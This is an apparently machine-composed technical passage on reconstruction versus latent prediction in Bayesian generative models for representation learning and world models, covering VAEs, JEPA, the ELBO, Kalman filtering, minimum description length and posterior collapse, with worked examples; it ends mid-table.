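# Reconstruction and Prediction in Bayesian Generative Models for Representation Learning and World Modelling

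## The choice between reconstructing data, predicting it, or both

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that turns raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a shorter list of numbers that other programs can use more easily. World modelling applies this idea to things that change. A world model predicts how an environment will develop, often given the actions of an agent inside it, such as a robot or a video game player. Labels are expensive in both fields, so researchers mostly derive the training signal from the data itself, an approach called self-supervised learning.

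The survey *World Models* (2026) describes reconstruction as the earliest and most widely used training signal for world models. The model compresses an observation, rebuilds it from the compressed version, and is penalised for the difference. Bayesian generative models give this method a statistical justification by treating the compressed version as a hidden cause of the data. The main alternative is to train a network to predict its own compressed version of something it has not seen, without reconstructing pixels. Anyone building a representation or a world model has to choose one of these methods or combine them.

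### The vocabulary

Suppose a camera films cars approaching a fork in the road. A *representation* is a small set of numbers that stands in for a frame, such as the car's position and heading. An *encoder* is a function that computes the representation from the frame's pixels, and a *decoder* produces an image from the representation. A *latent variable* is a quantity that the model uses to explain the data but that nobody observes directly, such as which branch the driver intends to take. The models discussed here infer their latent variables from each observation and use them as the representation.

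A *generative model* is a joint probability distribution over observations x and latent variables z. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) gives the simplest kind as p(x, z) = p(z) p(x | z). The *prior* p(z) is the distribution of the latent before any data are observed, and the *likelihood* p(x | z) is the probability of an observation for each value of the latent. For example, if 70% of drivers go left and the rest go right, and a certain blurred frame appears with probability 0.3 when the driver is going left and 0.1 when the driver is going right, then the *evidence* p(x), the overall probability of that frame, is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.24. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior* p(z | x), the distribution of the latent after seeing the frame, in which the probability of "left" rises from 0.7 to 0.21 / 0.24 = 0.875.

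When the data are real images and the decoder is a neural network, computing the evidence means averaging over every value of a latent that may have dozens of dimensions, and neither the evidence nor the posterior has a usable formula. The variational autoencoder (VAE) instead trains an encoder to output an approximate posterior while maximising a lower bound on the log evidence, called the ELBO.

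Information theory measures, in bits, how much information a latent holds. *Entropy* is the average uncertainty in a variable. A driver's turn has 1 bit of entropy if left and right are equally likely, about 0.88 bits if the split is 70/30, and none if the driver always goes left. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty in another. For the 70/30 driver, an indicator light that the driver always uses correctly carries the full 0.88 bits about the turn, and one that blinks at random carries none. *KL divergence* measures how much one distribution differs from another. In the example, the divergence of the 87.5/12.5 posterior from the 70/30 prior is about 0.12 bits, and it would be zero only if the frame had left the prior unchanged.

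### Three training targets

The encoder is f, the decoder is g, and the predictor h is a network that maps one latent to another. The input observation is x, and y is a different observation of the same scene, such as the next frame or a masked part of the picture. The double bars below stand for the sum of squared differences between corresponding entries.

| Target | Loss | At the fork |
|---|---|---|
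| The same observation | ‖x − g(f(x))‖² | Redraw the current frame |
| Another observation, in pixels | ‖y − g(h(f(x)))‖² | Draw the next frame |
| Another observation's latent | ‖f(y) − h(f(x))‖² | Predict the encoder's output for the next frame |

An ordinary autoencoder reconstructs the current frame, and training it with squared error has a Bayesian interpretation. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that if the model assumes that pixels follow a Gaussian distribution around the decoder's output g(z), with standard deviation τ, the log-likelihood equals −‖x − g(z)‖² / (2τ²) plus a constant. For a fixed τ, maximizing the likelihood is therefore equivalent to minimizing the squared error.

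Reconstructing the current frame and predicting the next one reward different latents, though people often confuse the two losses because both measure error on decoded pixels and so count as reconstruction objectives. A single frame of a moving car does not show its speed, so a latent can hold everything needed to reconstruct that frame without encoding speed. Predicting the next frame requires the speed, so the prediction loss rewards an encoder that infers it from several earlier frames.

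*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) relates these requirements in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. If a latent supports prediction of the next observation, and the encoder can update the latent step by step as observations arrive, then the latent also supports prediction of the next latent. The converse does not hold, so predicting observations, such as pixels, is the stricter requirement. Much of the debate is about whether this extra strictness helps.

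The best-known design for predicting latents is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which has encoders and a predictor but no decoder. Yann LeCun proposed it in the 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The encoders for x and y can be different networks, so x could be video and y sound. The predictor may also take an extra variable for information about y that x doesn't determine. LeCun gives the example of a car at a fork in the road. The encoders keep the car's position and velocity but drop the roadside trees, and a binary extra variable indicates whether the car goes left or right. The model is scored using whichever value of that variable better fits the actual outcome.

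Latent prediction can *collapse*, meaning that the encoder maps all inputs, or many of them, to the same latent. In the third loss, the network produces both the prediction and its target, so an encoder that outputs the same constant for every frame, with a predictor that returns that constant, gets a loss of zero without learning anything. Gögl and Yau (2026) note in *Var-JEPA* that two popular remedies, blocking the gradient through the target and computing the target with a slow-moving copy of the encoder, may help in practice but do not remove the constant solutions from the objective. Other remedies add a penalty, such as SIGReg, that keeps the latents spread out.

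Decoding closes the hole in a different way. With a constant latent, a decoder can only draw the same picture every time, and its best choice is the average frame, which scores badly as soon as frames differ. *Re-JEPA* (2026), a model for tracking movement from the electrical activity of muscles, uses this by reconstructing features of the signal after the latent prediction step. Those features come from the recording itself and do not move when the encoder changes, so a completely collapsed latent can no longer satisfy the loss. (LeCun uses "collapse" more broadly, for any model that gives nearly the same score to every possible outcome. In that sense an autoencoder collapses too if its latent is large enough to copy the input.)

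Reconstruction and prediction can also be combined. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares plain reconstruction, pixel prediction and latent prediction as ways to shape the latents of a video world model. In every condition, latent prediction gave the lowest perceptual error, a measure of how different two images look to a person, and its advantage was largest when the generator ran for only two sampling steps. Reconstruction quality cannot explain this advantage, since every version reconstructed its input about equally well. However, a contrastive variant, which also trains on mismatched pairs, scored slightly better on one standard measure of video quality.

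### What the state of a world model is for

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a world model that fills in what the sensors miss and predicts plausible future states. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, illustrates both functions with a photograph of a diver in mid-air. A viewer infers the pool below the edge of the picture and expects a splash a second or two later, though the photograph shows neither.

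In a typical design of the kind Oh describes, a recurrent state accumulates past observations and actions, an encoder combines it with the new observation to produce a latent, and a dynamics model predicts the next latent from the recurrent state alone. To plan, the agent proposes an action, the dynamics model predicts a latent, and the model feeds that latent back in as though it came from a real observation. This repeats for as many steps as the plan needs, producing an imagined sequence called a rollout. Because each step builds on the one before, a latent that leaves out the car's speed spoils every step after the first, even if it describes the present well. Planning doesn't use the decoder, which can help train the latent and lets people see what the model predicts. A designer who needs neither can drop it.

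Ideally, the state would be a *belief state*, the full probability distribution over the true state of the world given everything the agent has seen and done. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates the standard result that an exact belief state, together with known dynamics and rewards, is enough both to forecast observations and to choose the best actions. No trained model has an exact belief state, and an approximate one can be good enough for forecasting but not for choosing actions. For example, two doors in a game may lead to identical-looking rooms when only one of them earns points. A state that doesn't distinguish the doors can still forecast the screen perfectly, but it is useless for choosing between them. Kim makes a similar distinction between predicting what happens in recorded video and predicting what would have happened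 after a different action, which can't be determined from correlations in passively collected data without further assumptions or experiments.

A representation can't be scored without saying what it is for. Moving leaves by the roadside are irrelevant to a driver but essential to someone checking the trees for disease. Labels specify the task, and *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) accordingly describes representations learned through label prediction as task-dependent. Squared reconstruction error also favours some information, because weighting every pixel equally gives the most influence to whatever fills most of the frame or varies most.

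Mutual information is not a neutral measure of representations either. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026) point out in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* that it stays the same under any invertible transformation. A latent scrambled by a reversible code carries exactly as many bits about the frame as before, but a linear probe, a simple regression fitted on the frozen latent, may no longer find the car in it. For robots, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) proposes that a latent keep what future rewards and actions depend on and discard the remaining pixels, which sounds about right. However, the same survey notes that a compact latent may lack the quantities a person would check to see whether a prediction makes physical sense.

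### The dispute

In 2022, LeCun argued that the world is only partly predictable, and that a network that must output the next video frame has to predict every leaf, using capacity that could have gone to the cars. A probability distribution over all possible next frames would avoid false precision, but in September slides, LeCun (2025) still called such models intractable for high-dimensional continuous data like video. A JEPA avoids the problem because its encoder can discard the leaves before the model computes an error. The Bayesian reply is that a generative model can already account for the leaves in its likelihood, which specifies how observations scatter around the decoder's output. Kingma and Welling describe details that the modeller does not know or care about as noise. If the leaves are treated this way, the latent has more capacity for the cars. Gögl and Yau go further and call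 the separation between JEPA and generative modelling "largely rhetorical". They interpret the JEPA predictor as a learned prior over the next latent, and the usual JEPA as a special case with the randomness removed.

In *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026) studied a toy system whose hidden state they knew. They write that a correct generative model could in theory leave all the noise to the reconstruction error, but that this is difficult to achieve in practice. Kingma and Welling themselves warn that generative models make stronger assumptions than models that learn only the mapping they need, and often have larger errors when those assumptions are wrong.

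The better choice may depend on the data. In a theoretical analysis of linear models, *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found reconstruction preferable when the irrelevant features are small, because it then needs less careful tailoring of the distortions applied to the training data. They found latent methods preferable when those features are large. Linear models are far simpler than video models, but the result at least ties the choice to a measurable property of the data.

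A probabilistic formulation no longer separates reconstructive models from predictive ones very cleanly. Var-JEPA puts decoders back into a JEPA and trains the whole model with an ELBO, whereas *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) borrows latent-variable inference from the VAE but has no reconstruction objective. The decoder is still in dispute, and there are practical reasons for wanting one that have little to do with representation quality. Many robot controllers take camera images as input. As the robotics researcher animajumdar observes in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, testing such a controller in a simulator means generating complete images.

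### The order of decisions

Choosing an objective starts with deciding what the latent is for, because that determines which parts of the observation are distractors, such as the leaves, which vary without mattering. The next step is to write down a generative model, including its noise model, even if the decoder is later dropped, because this forces a decision about which part of the model should account for the distractors. After that, the model can be fitted and the latents inspected, since a low loss doesn't show what they encode. If they mostly encode distractors, the next step is to find out why before changing the objective, because a latent that is too small or a poor noise model can produce the same symptom as a bad training target.

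The natural next step is latent prediction, with some protection against collapse. The new loss may amount to fitting a generative model, which is worth checking because less would then have changed than it seems. If each objective keeps something that the other loses, the two can be combined, but this requires choosing a weight between them. The last step is to use the model in an agent or a robot, because a good forecasting score does not guarantee good decisions.

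## Writing down a generative model and what it guarantees

Choosing a prior p(z) and a likelihood p(x | z) determines every other probability that involves x and z, because all of them follow from the product p(x, z) = p(z) p(x | z). For example, Kingma and Welling model black-and-white images with a standard Gaussian prior on every latent dimension and a neural network that turns z into one probability per pixel. Given z, each pixel is white with that probability, independently of the others. Averaging over z generally makes the pixels dependent, so p(x) can be very complicated even though the prior and the likelihood are simple.

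The theoretical case for such a model is that, after fitting it once, a user can compute the correct forecast of any quantity that depends on z, including the future, without training on a separate objective for it.

### Why the posterior is enough

Let y be something a user wants to know, such as the next frame or whether a car will pass a certain petrol station. Assume that y depends on the observation x only through the latent z, so that x tells nothing more about y to anyone who already has z. In symbols, p(y | z, x) = p(y | z). Then:

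p(y | x) = ∫ p(y, z | x) dz

= ∫ p(y | z, x) p(z | x) dz

= ∫ p(y | z) p(z | x) dz

The first line averages over the unknown latent, the second splits a joint probability into two factors, and the third uses the assumption. In the last line, x appears only in the posterior p(z | x). Two frames with the same posterior therefore give the same forecast of every such y, and once the posterior is stored, the frame is no longer needed for these forecasts.

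The blurred frame raised the probability of "left" at the fork to 0.875. Suppose that the petrol station is on the left road, that 90% of drivers who turn left pass it, and that 20% of those who turn right pass it later on a detour. The probability that this driver passes it is 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.8125. Treating the left turn as certain would give 0.9 instead. The proof applies to predictions that use the whole posterior, so it doesn't cover a prediction based only on the single best guess.

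A new question about the same driver needs a new p(y | z), but the posterior stays the same. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) contrasts this reuse with the common practice of training a network end to end on one conditional distribution. A learned p(x) can serve tasks in which different parts of the data are missing, such as completing an image or predicting text. Reuse helps most when labels are scarce. Kingma and Welling note that with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, a generative model can use the unlabelled data to improve a classifier.

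Sufficiency guarantees that the posterior keeps everything relevant to y, but not that it discards anything else. A latent that copies the whole frame also satisfies the assumption, and its posterior is just as sufficient. A latent is useful only if p(y | z) is easier to learn than p(y | x), which no theorem guarantees.

### Extending the argument to time

In a state-space model, the latent changes over time. The modeller writes down a transition distribution p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) and an observation distribution p(xₜ | zₜ), and the probability of a whole sequence is the product of these terms over all time steps. This product assumes that the current state depends on the past only through the previous state, and that the current observation depends on everything else only through the current state (Särkkä and Svensson, 2023, *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing*).

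These assumptions are the condition from the proof above, with the whole past in the role of x and the whole future in the role of y. Gregor, Papamakarios and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Variational Auto-Encoder*, write the result as

p(xₜ₊₁, …, x_T | x₁, …, xₜ) = ∫ p(zₜ | x₁, …, xₜ) p(xₜ₊₁, …, x_T | zₜ) dzₜ.

The first factor under the integral is the *filtering posterior*, another name for the belief state. The second follows from the model's transition and observation distributions. The model and the belief state therefore determine every forecast, however far ahead.

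Computing the belief state from the entire history would take longer with every new frame. Särkkä and Svensson avoid this with a recursion whose cost per step is constant, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the version for an agent that acts. Write hₜ for the history of observations and actions up to time t, and aₜ for the action at time t. A prediction step pushes the old belief through the transition model:

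p(zₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) = ∫ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) p(zₜ₋₁ | hₜ₋₁) dzₜ₋₁

An update step then multiplies the result by the likelihood of the new observation and rescales it so that the probabilities sum to one:

p(zₜ | hₜ) ∝ p(xₜ | zₜ) p(zₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

As the previous section noted, an exact belief state is also enough for choosing actions. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives two requirements for any summary of the history to be enough. The agent must be able to update the summary from its last value, the last action and the new observation, and the summary must give the same probabilities for the hidden state as the full history does. Belief states meet both requirements, a result the paper credits to Åström in 1965.

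### One step of a Kalman filter

When the transition and observation models are linear and all the noise is Gaussian, the belief state is always Gaussian, and the recursion, called the Kalman filter, reduces to a few multiplications. For example, suppose the latent is a car's sideways distance from the centre of its lane, with prior mean 0 and variance 1. A sensor measures this distance with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the reading is x = 2.

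The filter moves its mean from the prior mean towards the reading by a fraction called the gain. The gain is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior and noise variances, here 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. The posterior mean is 0 + 0.5 × (2 − 0) = 1. The posterior variance is (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5, half the prior variance.

Suppose that the distance at the next moment is 0.95 times the current one plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.0975. This variance equals 1 − 0.95², which keeps the variance of the distance at 1 without any readings. The forecast has mean 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and variance 0.95² × 0.5 + 0.0975 ≈ 0.549. A forecast of the next reading has the same mean, but sensor noise raises its variance to about 1.549. After ten prediction steps without a new reading, the mean is about 0.60 and the variance about 0.82, so the forecast drifts back towards the prior as the reading gets older. If a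 second reading arrives after one step, its gain is 0.549 / 1.549 ≈ 0.35, lower than the first gain because the first reading has already reduced the uncertainty.

No prediction loss appeared anywhere in this calculation. The figure 0.95 does have to come from data, but fitting the sequence model supplies it, because the chain rule of probability splits the log evidence of a sequence into a sum of one-step forecasts:

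log p(x₁, …, x_T) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

A model with the wrong transition coefficient makes worse one-step forecasts, so its evidence is lower on average. Maximising the evidence of a video therefore already trains the model to forecast. A VAE fitted to shuffled single frames does not learn to forecast, because it has no transition distribution.

In the linear Gaussian case, an even smaller summary is enough for control. Zhu restates the classical result that, when costs are quadratic in the state and the action, the best controller treats the posterior mean as the true state and can ignore the posterior variance. Outside that setting, the variance can matter. For example, a driver who is unsure of a lorry's position should behave differently from one who has the same estimate and is certain of it.

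### Deriving the ELBO

With a neural decoder the exact evidence is out of reach, so training needs a substitute. Take any distribution q(z | x) that is easy to sample from, such as a Gaussian whose mean and variance an encoder computes from x. The derivation that Kingma and Welling use begins with the fact that log p(x) does not depend on z, so averaging it over q changes nothing:

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x)]

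Bayes' rule gives p(x) = p(x, z) / p(z | x). Substituting this, then multiplying and dividing by q(z | x) inside the logarithm, gives

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x, z) / q(z | x)] + E_q[log q(z | x) / p(z | x)].

Each logarithm covers the whole fraction after it. The last term is the KL divergence from the true posterior to q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals the true posterior. The other term must then be a lower bound on the log evidence, and this is the ELBO. Writing p(x, z) as p(z) p(x | z) splits it into the form that people use for training:

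ELBO = E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first part measures how well latents drawn from q reconstruct the observation. The second is the penalty for moving q away from the prior. The fork is small enough that we can check the algebra by hand. With the earlier likelihoods of 0.3 and 0.1, the log evidence is log₂ 0.24 ≈ −2.059 bits. The table compares three choices of q, with values in bits.

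| Probability that q gives to "left" | Reconstruction term | Penalty | ELBO | Gap to log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 (the true posterior) | −1.935 | 0.124 | −2.059 | 0 |
| 0.7 (the prior) | −2.212 | 0 | −2.212 | 0.154 |
| 1 (certain of "left") | −1.737 | 0.515 | −2.252 | 0.193 |

The overconfident q reconstructs the frame best but has the lowest ELBO of the three. Training an autoencoder on reconstruction error alone would select it.

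Raising the ELBO with respect to the encoder narrows the gap between the ELBO and the evidence, and raising it with respect to the decoder approximately increases the evidence. Kingma and Welling call this "two for one". The same steps work for a sequence. The prior for each state is then the transition model's distribution given the previous state, so the penalty at time t measures how far the inferred latent is from the transition model's prediction. An ELBO for video thus contains a comparison between a predicted latent and an inferred one, and it also keeps the decoder.

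### Why the evidence penalises needless complexity

A more flexible model can always fit a data set at least as well as a simpler one that it contains, so comparing best fits is a poor way to choose between models. *Bayesian Interpolation* (MacKay, 1992) explains why the evidence doesn't have this defect. A model's evidence must sum to one over all possible data sets. A flexible model spreads that total over more data sets and so gives less to each.

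Suppose ten drivers reach the fork. Under a rigid model, each turns left with probability 0.5, so any particular sequence of ten turns has evidence 1/1024. A flexible model leaves that probability unknown, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. If five drivers turn left, the flexible model's best setting is 0.5, which fits exactly as well as the rigid model, but its evidence, averaged over all settings, is only 1/2772. If nine turn left, its evidence is 1/110, much higher than the rigid model's. As the number of left turns rises from five, the flexible model's evidence first exceeds the rigid model's at eight, so seven out of ten is not lopsided enough to justify the extra parameter.

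MacKay calls the ratio of the evidence to the best-fit likelihood the *Occam factor*, after the principle of avoiding needlessly complex explanations. It is about 0.37 in the five-five case. For a single parameter, it is roughly the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. MacKay pictures a flexible model as a collection of submodels, only one of which remains plausible given the data, and the Occam factor is one over the number of submodels. It measures how finely the model must be tuned to fit the data, not how long the model takes to run.

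For deep generative models, it matters a great deal which unknowns the evidence averages over. MacKay averages over the parameters. A standard VAE averages over the latent z but uses a single best setting of the decoder weights, since the posterior over a neural network's weights is generally intractable. The ELBO therefore penalizes information in the latent but not the size of the decoder. If the decoder ignores a latent dimension and the prior treats the dimensions as independent, the true posterior for that dimension equals its prior and the penalty for it is zero. Training can therefore switch off extra latent dimensions, but the ELBO provides no similar mechanism for extra decoder layers.

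*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, 2022) shows that even the full evidence can be negatively correlated with performance on new data, and that tuning a model's settings by it can cause underfitting as well as overfitting. The chain rule above suggests that this is partly because the evidence includes the forecasts a model makes before seeing much data, which depend heavily on the prior, whereas a user cares about the forecasts it makes after seeing all of it. The paper also finds that a conditional version of the evidence, which scores the model on part of the data after it has learned from the rest, follows generalisation more closely.

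### The same quantity as the length of a message

By Shannon's coding theorem, the shortest code for an event of probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a model with higher evidence gives a shorter description of the data. The principle of *minimum description length* is to choose the model with the shortest total description. Hinton and Zemel used this principle to derive a training objective for autoencoders in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* (1993), about two decades before the VAE.

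Hinton and Zemel imagine a sender who transmits each input as a code, which takes −log₂ p(z) bits, and then a correction that turns the decoder's output into the exact input, which takes −log₂ p(x | z) bits. The receiver also needs the decoder's weights, but they leave out the bits needed to send these, assuming there is enough data to make that number negligible. Their objective, like a VAE's, therefore doesn't account for the decoder's size.

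At the fork, sending the frame with the code "left" takes 0.515 + 1.737 ≈ 2.25 bits, and with "right" it takes 1.737 + 3.322 ≈ 5.06 bits. Always choosing "left" gives the shorter message, but it is still 0.19 bits longer than the 2.06 bits given by the evidence. Hinton and Zemel close this gap with the "bits-back" argument. The sender has a stream of random bits to transmit anyway, and uses some of them to pick the code at random. After decoding everything, the receiver can rerun the sender's learning algorithm, reconstruct the probabilities behind each choice and recover those random bits. Since the sender no longer needs to transmit them separately, we subtract them from the message length. If the sender picks "left" with probability 0.875, the average message length rises to about 2.60 bits. The receiver recovers an average of about 0.54 bits, the entropy of the choice, so the net length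 is 2.06 bits.

The net code length, which is the average code length minus the entropy, is the negative of the ELBO. It has the same form as the Helmholtz free energy of a physical system, and the true posterior minimises it. Any other choice of probabilities increases the net length by its KL divergence from the posterior, in bits, which is the same gap as in the derivation above.

Hinton and Zemel tested the idea on 200 small images of smooth curves. Each image had 96 pixels but only five degrees of freedom, the heights of five control points. Their network had four groups of six hidden units and used one unit from each group to describe an image. Each group learned to represent the height of one segment of the curve. On new images, this network needed about 18 bits to correct the reconstruction and 7 for the code, while a single group of 24 units needed 36 and 4. A linear network with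 24 hidden units, close to principal components analysis, needed slightly fewer bits than the grouped network for the correction but many more for the code. Ranking by reconstruction alone would have put the linear network first, ahead of the network that recovered the structure of the images.

Dayan and colleagues continued this line of work with the Helmholtz machine, published in 1995. Kingma and Welling say it inspired the VAE and was perhaps the first model with a *recognition model*, a network that infers latents from data, as a modern encoder does. It was trained with wake-sleep, which was inefficient and did not optimise a single objective. The VAE trains both its recognition and generative networks on one objective, the ELBO.

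### What has to be true for the guarantees to hold

The results above assume that the model class contains the process that produced the data, inference is exact, the model has enough capacity, and its variables are the ones the user wants. Each assumption supports a different conclusion, so it helps to know which one has failed before blaming the whole approach.

MacKay acknowledges the first premise, that fitting a model starts by assuming one of the candidates is true, and that Bayes' rule doesn't help us invent a better candidate. If the assumption is wrong, the three-line proof still holds for the model's own probabilities, but no longer for the world. Suppose a car moves steadily left or steadily right, and a state-space model's state contains its position but not its direction. The belief state is sufficient inside that model, but from any position it forecasts left and right with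 equal probability, even though two earlier frames would have shown the direction. A user therefore can't rely on the guarantee to discard the past and trust the forecast. A noise model that doesn't match the data does similar damage, which a later section examines. Maximising the likelihood still selects the candidate closest to the data distribution in KL divergence, although the closest model of x need not be the best for predicting y.

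Exact inference is possible for the Kalman filter but almost never for neural networks. With approximate inference, the encoder's output is not guaranteed to be sufficient, even if the generative model is perfect. At the fork, for example, the correct probability of passing the petrol station is 0.8125, but a user who averages over the prior instead of the posterior gets 0.69, and a user who is certain of "left" gets 0.9.

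Gregor and colleagues describe a less obvious version of this problem in sequence models. The usual encoder infers each state from the observations and a random sample of the previous state, so the sample carries some of the uncertainty about the past. If the sample is "left", the encoder's next distribution describes a car on the left road and no longer includes the chance that it went right. Recovering the full belief would mean resampling the previous state, then the one before it, and so on back to the start of the sequence. They instead train a network to compress the observations so far into a code for the belief, using a bound that involves only two neighbouring states at a time. On a simplified, partly hidden version of the game Pac-Man, this method reached a better likelihood than standard ways of training such models.

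Approximate inference also affects which model the training finds. Hinton and Zemel restricted their codes to independent choices in each group, and they noted that the wasted bits push the decoder's weights towards models in which the true posterior really is nearly independent. That can be welcome if independent latents are the goal. It does mean that a higher ELBO can reflect a model that is easier to invert, and not one with higher evidence. (Two models can also reach the same ELBO with very different latents, which the next section takes up.)

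When capacity is limited, a good model of x is no longer guaranteed to contain the information needed to predict y. A model that can represent both the cars and the leaves has a posterior sufficient for any question about either, but if it has room for only one, it keeps whichever improves the fit to x more, regardless of y. Hinton and Zemel treat principal components analysis as an extreme case, in which the designer fixes the number of hidden units, ignores the code length and minimises squared error. LeCun's complaint that a pixel-predicting network uses its capacity on leaves is essentially an objection to the assumption of sufficient capacity, not to the proof. A defender of generative models can fairly answer that a larger network would fix the problem, but whether a large enough network for real video is feasible is an empirical question.

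The remaining premise is easy to break without noticing. A modeller who assigns the leaves to the noise assumes that no question of interest depends on them. If someone later asks whether the trees are diseased, the condition p(y | z, x) = p(y | z) fails because the frame contains relevant information that the latent lacks, and increasing that model's evidence will not recover it. The same problem arises with rewards, since the control guarantee that Kim restates covers only rewards that are a function of the hidden state. The planner cannot account for rewards that depend on anything else.

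## Fitting the model and checking what its latent variables hold

People usually compare generative models by ELBO. This works for choosing a model of the data, but it can mislead someone choosing a representation. The evidence p(x) is an average over the latent, so two models can assign the same probability to every observation but infer completely different latents.

### Rate and distortion

In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) averaged the two parts of the negative ELBO over the data. They called the negative of the reconstruction term the *distortion* D and the KL penalty the *rate* R, so −ELBO = D + R. In Hinton and Zemel's message, the distortion is the length of the correction and the rate is the net length of the code.

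The two quantities bound the mutual information I between the observation and the latent:

H − D ≤ I ≤ R

Here H is the entropy of the data, which the modeller can't change. A latent that allows accurate reconstruction must hold a lot of information, and the rate R limits how much it can hold. Together the bounds give D + R ≥ H. A model that fits the data perfectly can therefore lie anywhere on the line D + R = H.

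Suppose each observation is a string of eight fair coin flips, so its entropy H is 8 bits. One model copies the whole string into its latent, with rate 8 and distortion 0. Another has an encoder that returns the prior for every input and a decoder that gives each of the 256 strings probability 1/256, with rate 0 and distortion 8. A third stores only the first three flips, with rate 3 and distortion 5. All three have a negative ELBO of 8 bits and describe the data correctly.

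Now suppose the last four flips always repeat the first four, which reduces H to 4 bits. If the decoder must produce each flip independently given the latent, the negative ELBO is 8 bits with an empty latent and 4 bits with a latent that stores the first four flips, so using the latent raises the ELBO. An *autoregressive* decoder produces the flips one at a time, conditioning each on the earlier ones, so it can copy the last four from the first four. Its negative ELBO can reach 4 bits with an empty latent, so storing the flips in the latent no longer raises the ELBO.

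Alemi and colleagues reproduced this on a toy problem. They generated data from a hidden variable that took two values with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and added enough noise that each observation carried 0.5 nats of information about it (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A VAE with a very flexible decoder matched the data distribution but had a rate of only 0.0002 nats, and dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same result. The same network, trained to minimise distortion at a target rate of 0.5 nats, also matched the data distribution, and its latents formed two clusters with about 70% and 30% of the probability.

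They saw the same thing on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, when they trained one architecture with different weights β on the rate R in the loss D + βR.

| β | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | ELBO (nats) | What the reconstructions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | −80.6 | Nothing about the input |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | −80.3 | The digit and its stroke width |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | −161 | Nearly every pixel |

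The top two models differ by only 0.3 nats in ELBO, but the first reconstructed an 8 as a 3. With β = 1, at most one of the twelve architectures tested kept the kind of information shown in the middle row.

### How a decoder comes to ignore its latent

In *posterior collapse*, the inferred distribution of some or all latent dimensions equals the prior for every input. Those dimensions then don't distinguish inputs, as in the collapse of a JEPA. But a generative model can still have a good score and produce convincing images, because the decoder can model the data by itself.

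*λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) explains step by step why training so often ends at a model whose latents hold no information, which a tie between models doesn't explain. In each latent dimension, the KL term pushes the posterior variance up towards the prior's, while the reconstruction term pushes it down to keep the signal readable. As the variance rises, the latent becomes noisier, the decoder relies on it less, and the reconstruction gradient shrinks. With an autoregressive decoder, this gradient shrinks faster than the KL term's opposing push, so a dimension that starts to drift towards the prior keeps going. During training the decoder also receives the true values of earlier pixels, which often make the next pixel easy to predict. When Demisse trained a standard VAE with such a decoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 378 of its 512 latent dimensions collapsed.

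*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) shows that the likelihood can cause posterior collapse even without any contribution from the encoder or the KL term, which seemed to be the cause and which many early remedies weakened. Suppose the data have variance 0.5 along some direction, and a linear decoder with weight w models that direction with one latent dimension. The model's variance there is w² plus the noise variance. With the noise variance fixed at 0.1, maximising the exact evidence gives w² = 0.4, and the latent holds about 1.16 bits. With the noise variance fixed at 1, the noise alone has more variance than the data, so the best weight is zero and the dimension collapses.

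Deep models behaved similarly. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on MNIST, and about 90% of the dimensions collapsed when the noise variance was fixed at 10, 27% at 1 and 3% at 0.1. Learning the variance from a starting value of 10 reduced the collapsed share only to 74%, and that model's ELBO on the training data was almost identical to that of the model with the variance fixed at 1 (−1022.2 against −1022.1).

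Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the linear analysis to nonlinear Gaussian VAEs in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*. They found that complete collapse becomes a stable solution once the noise variance exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction. On synthetic data, the KL divergence reached zero at the predicted noise variance. A modeller can compute this limit before training, though some dimensions may still collapse below it.

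Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, proved a more general result that holds even with exact inference. By Bayes' rule, the posterior equals the prior if and only if the likelihood is the same for every z. As an example, they fit a model with two clusters and a flexible decoder to data from two well-separated clusters. In one best fit, each model cluster matches a real one. Another fit has the same likelihood, but both of its clusters cover all the data, so the cluster label carries no information.

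Bad local optima can also cause collapse. Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, proved that even a slight nonlinearity in the decoder can create a local optimum where the latent is empty, although a perfect solution exists. They distinguish five situations that people call posterior collapse, and the table adds a usual response to each.

| Cause | What the modeller sees | Response |
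|---|---|---|
| The data don't need the dimension | Good score, good reconstructions | Leave it |
| Noise variance fixed too high | Poor reconstructions | Learn the variance |
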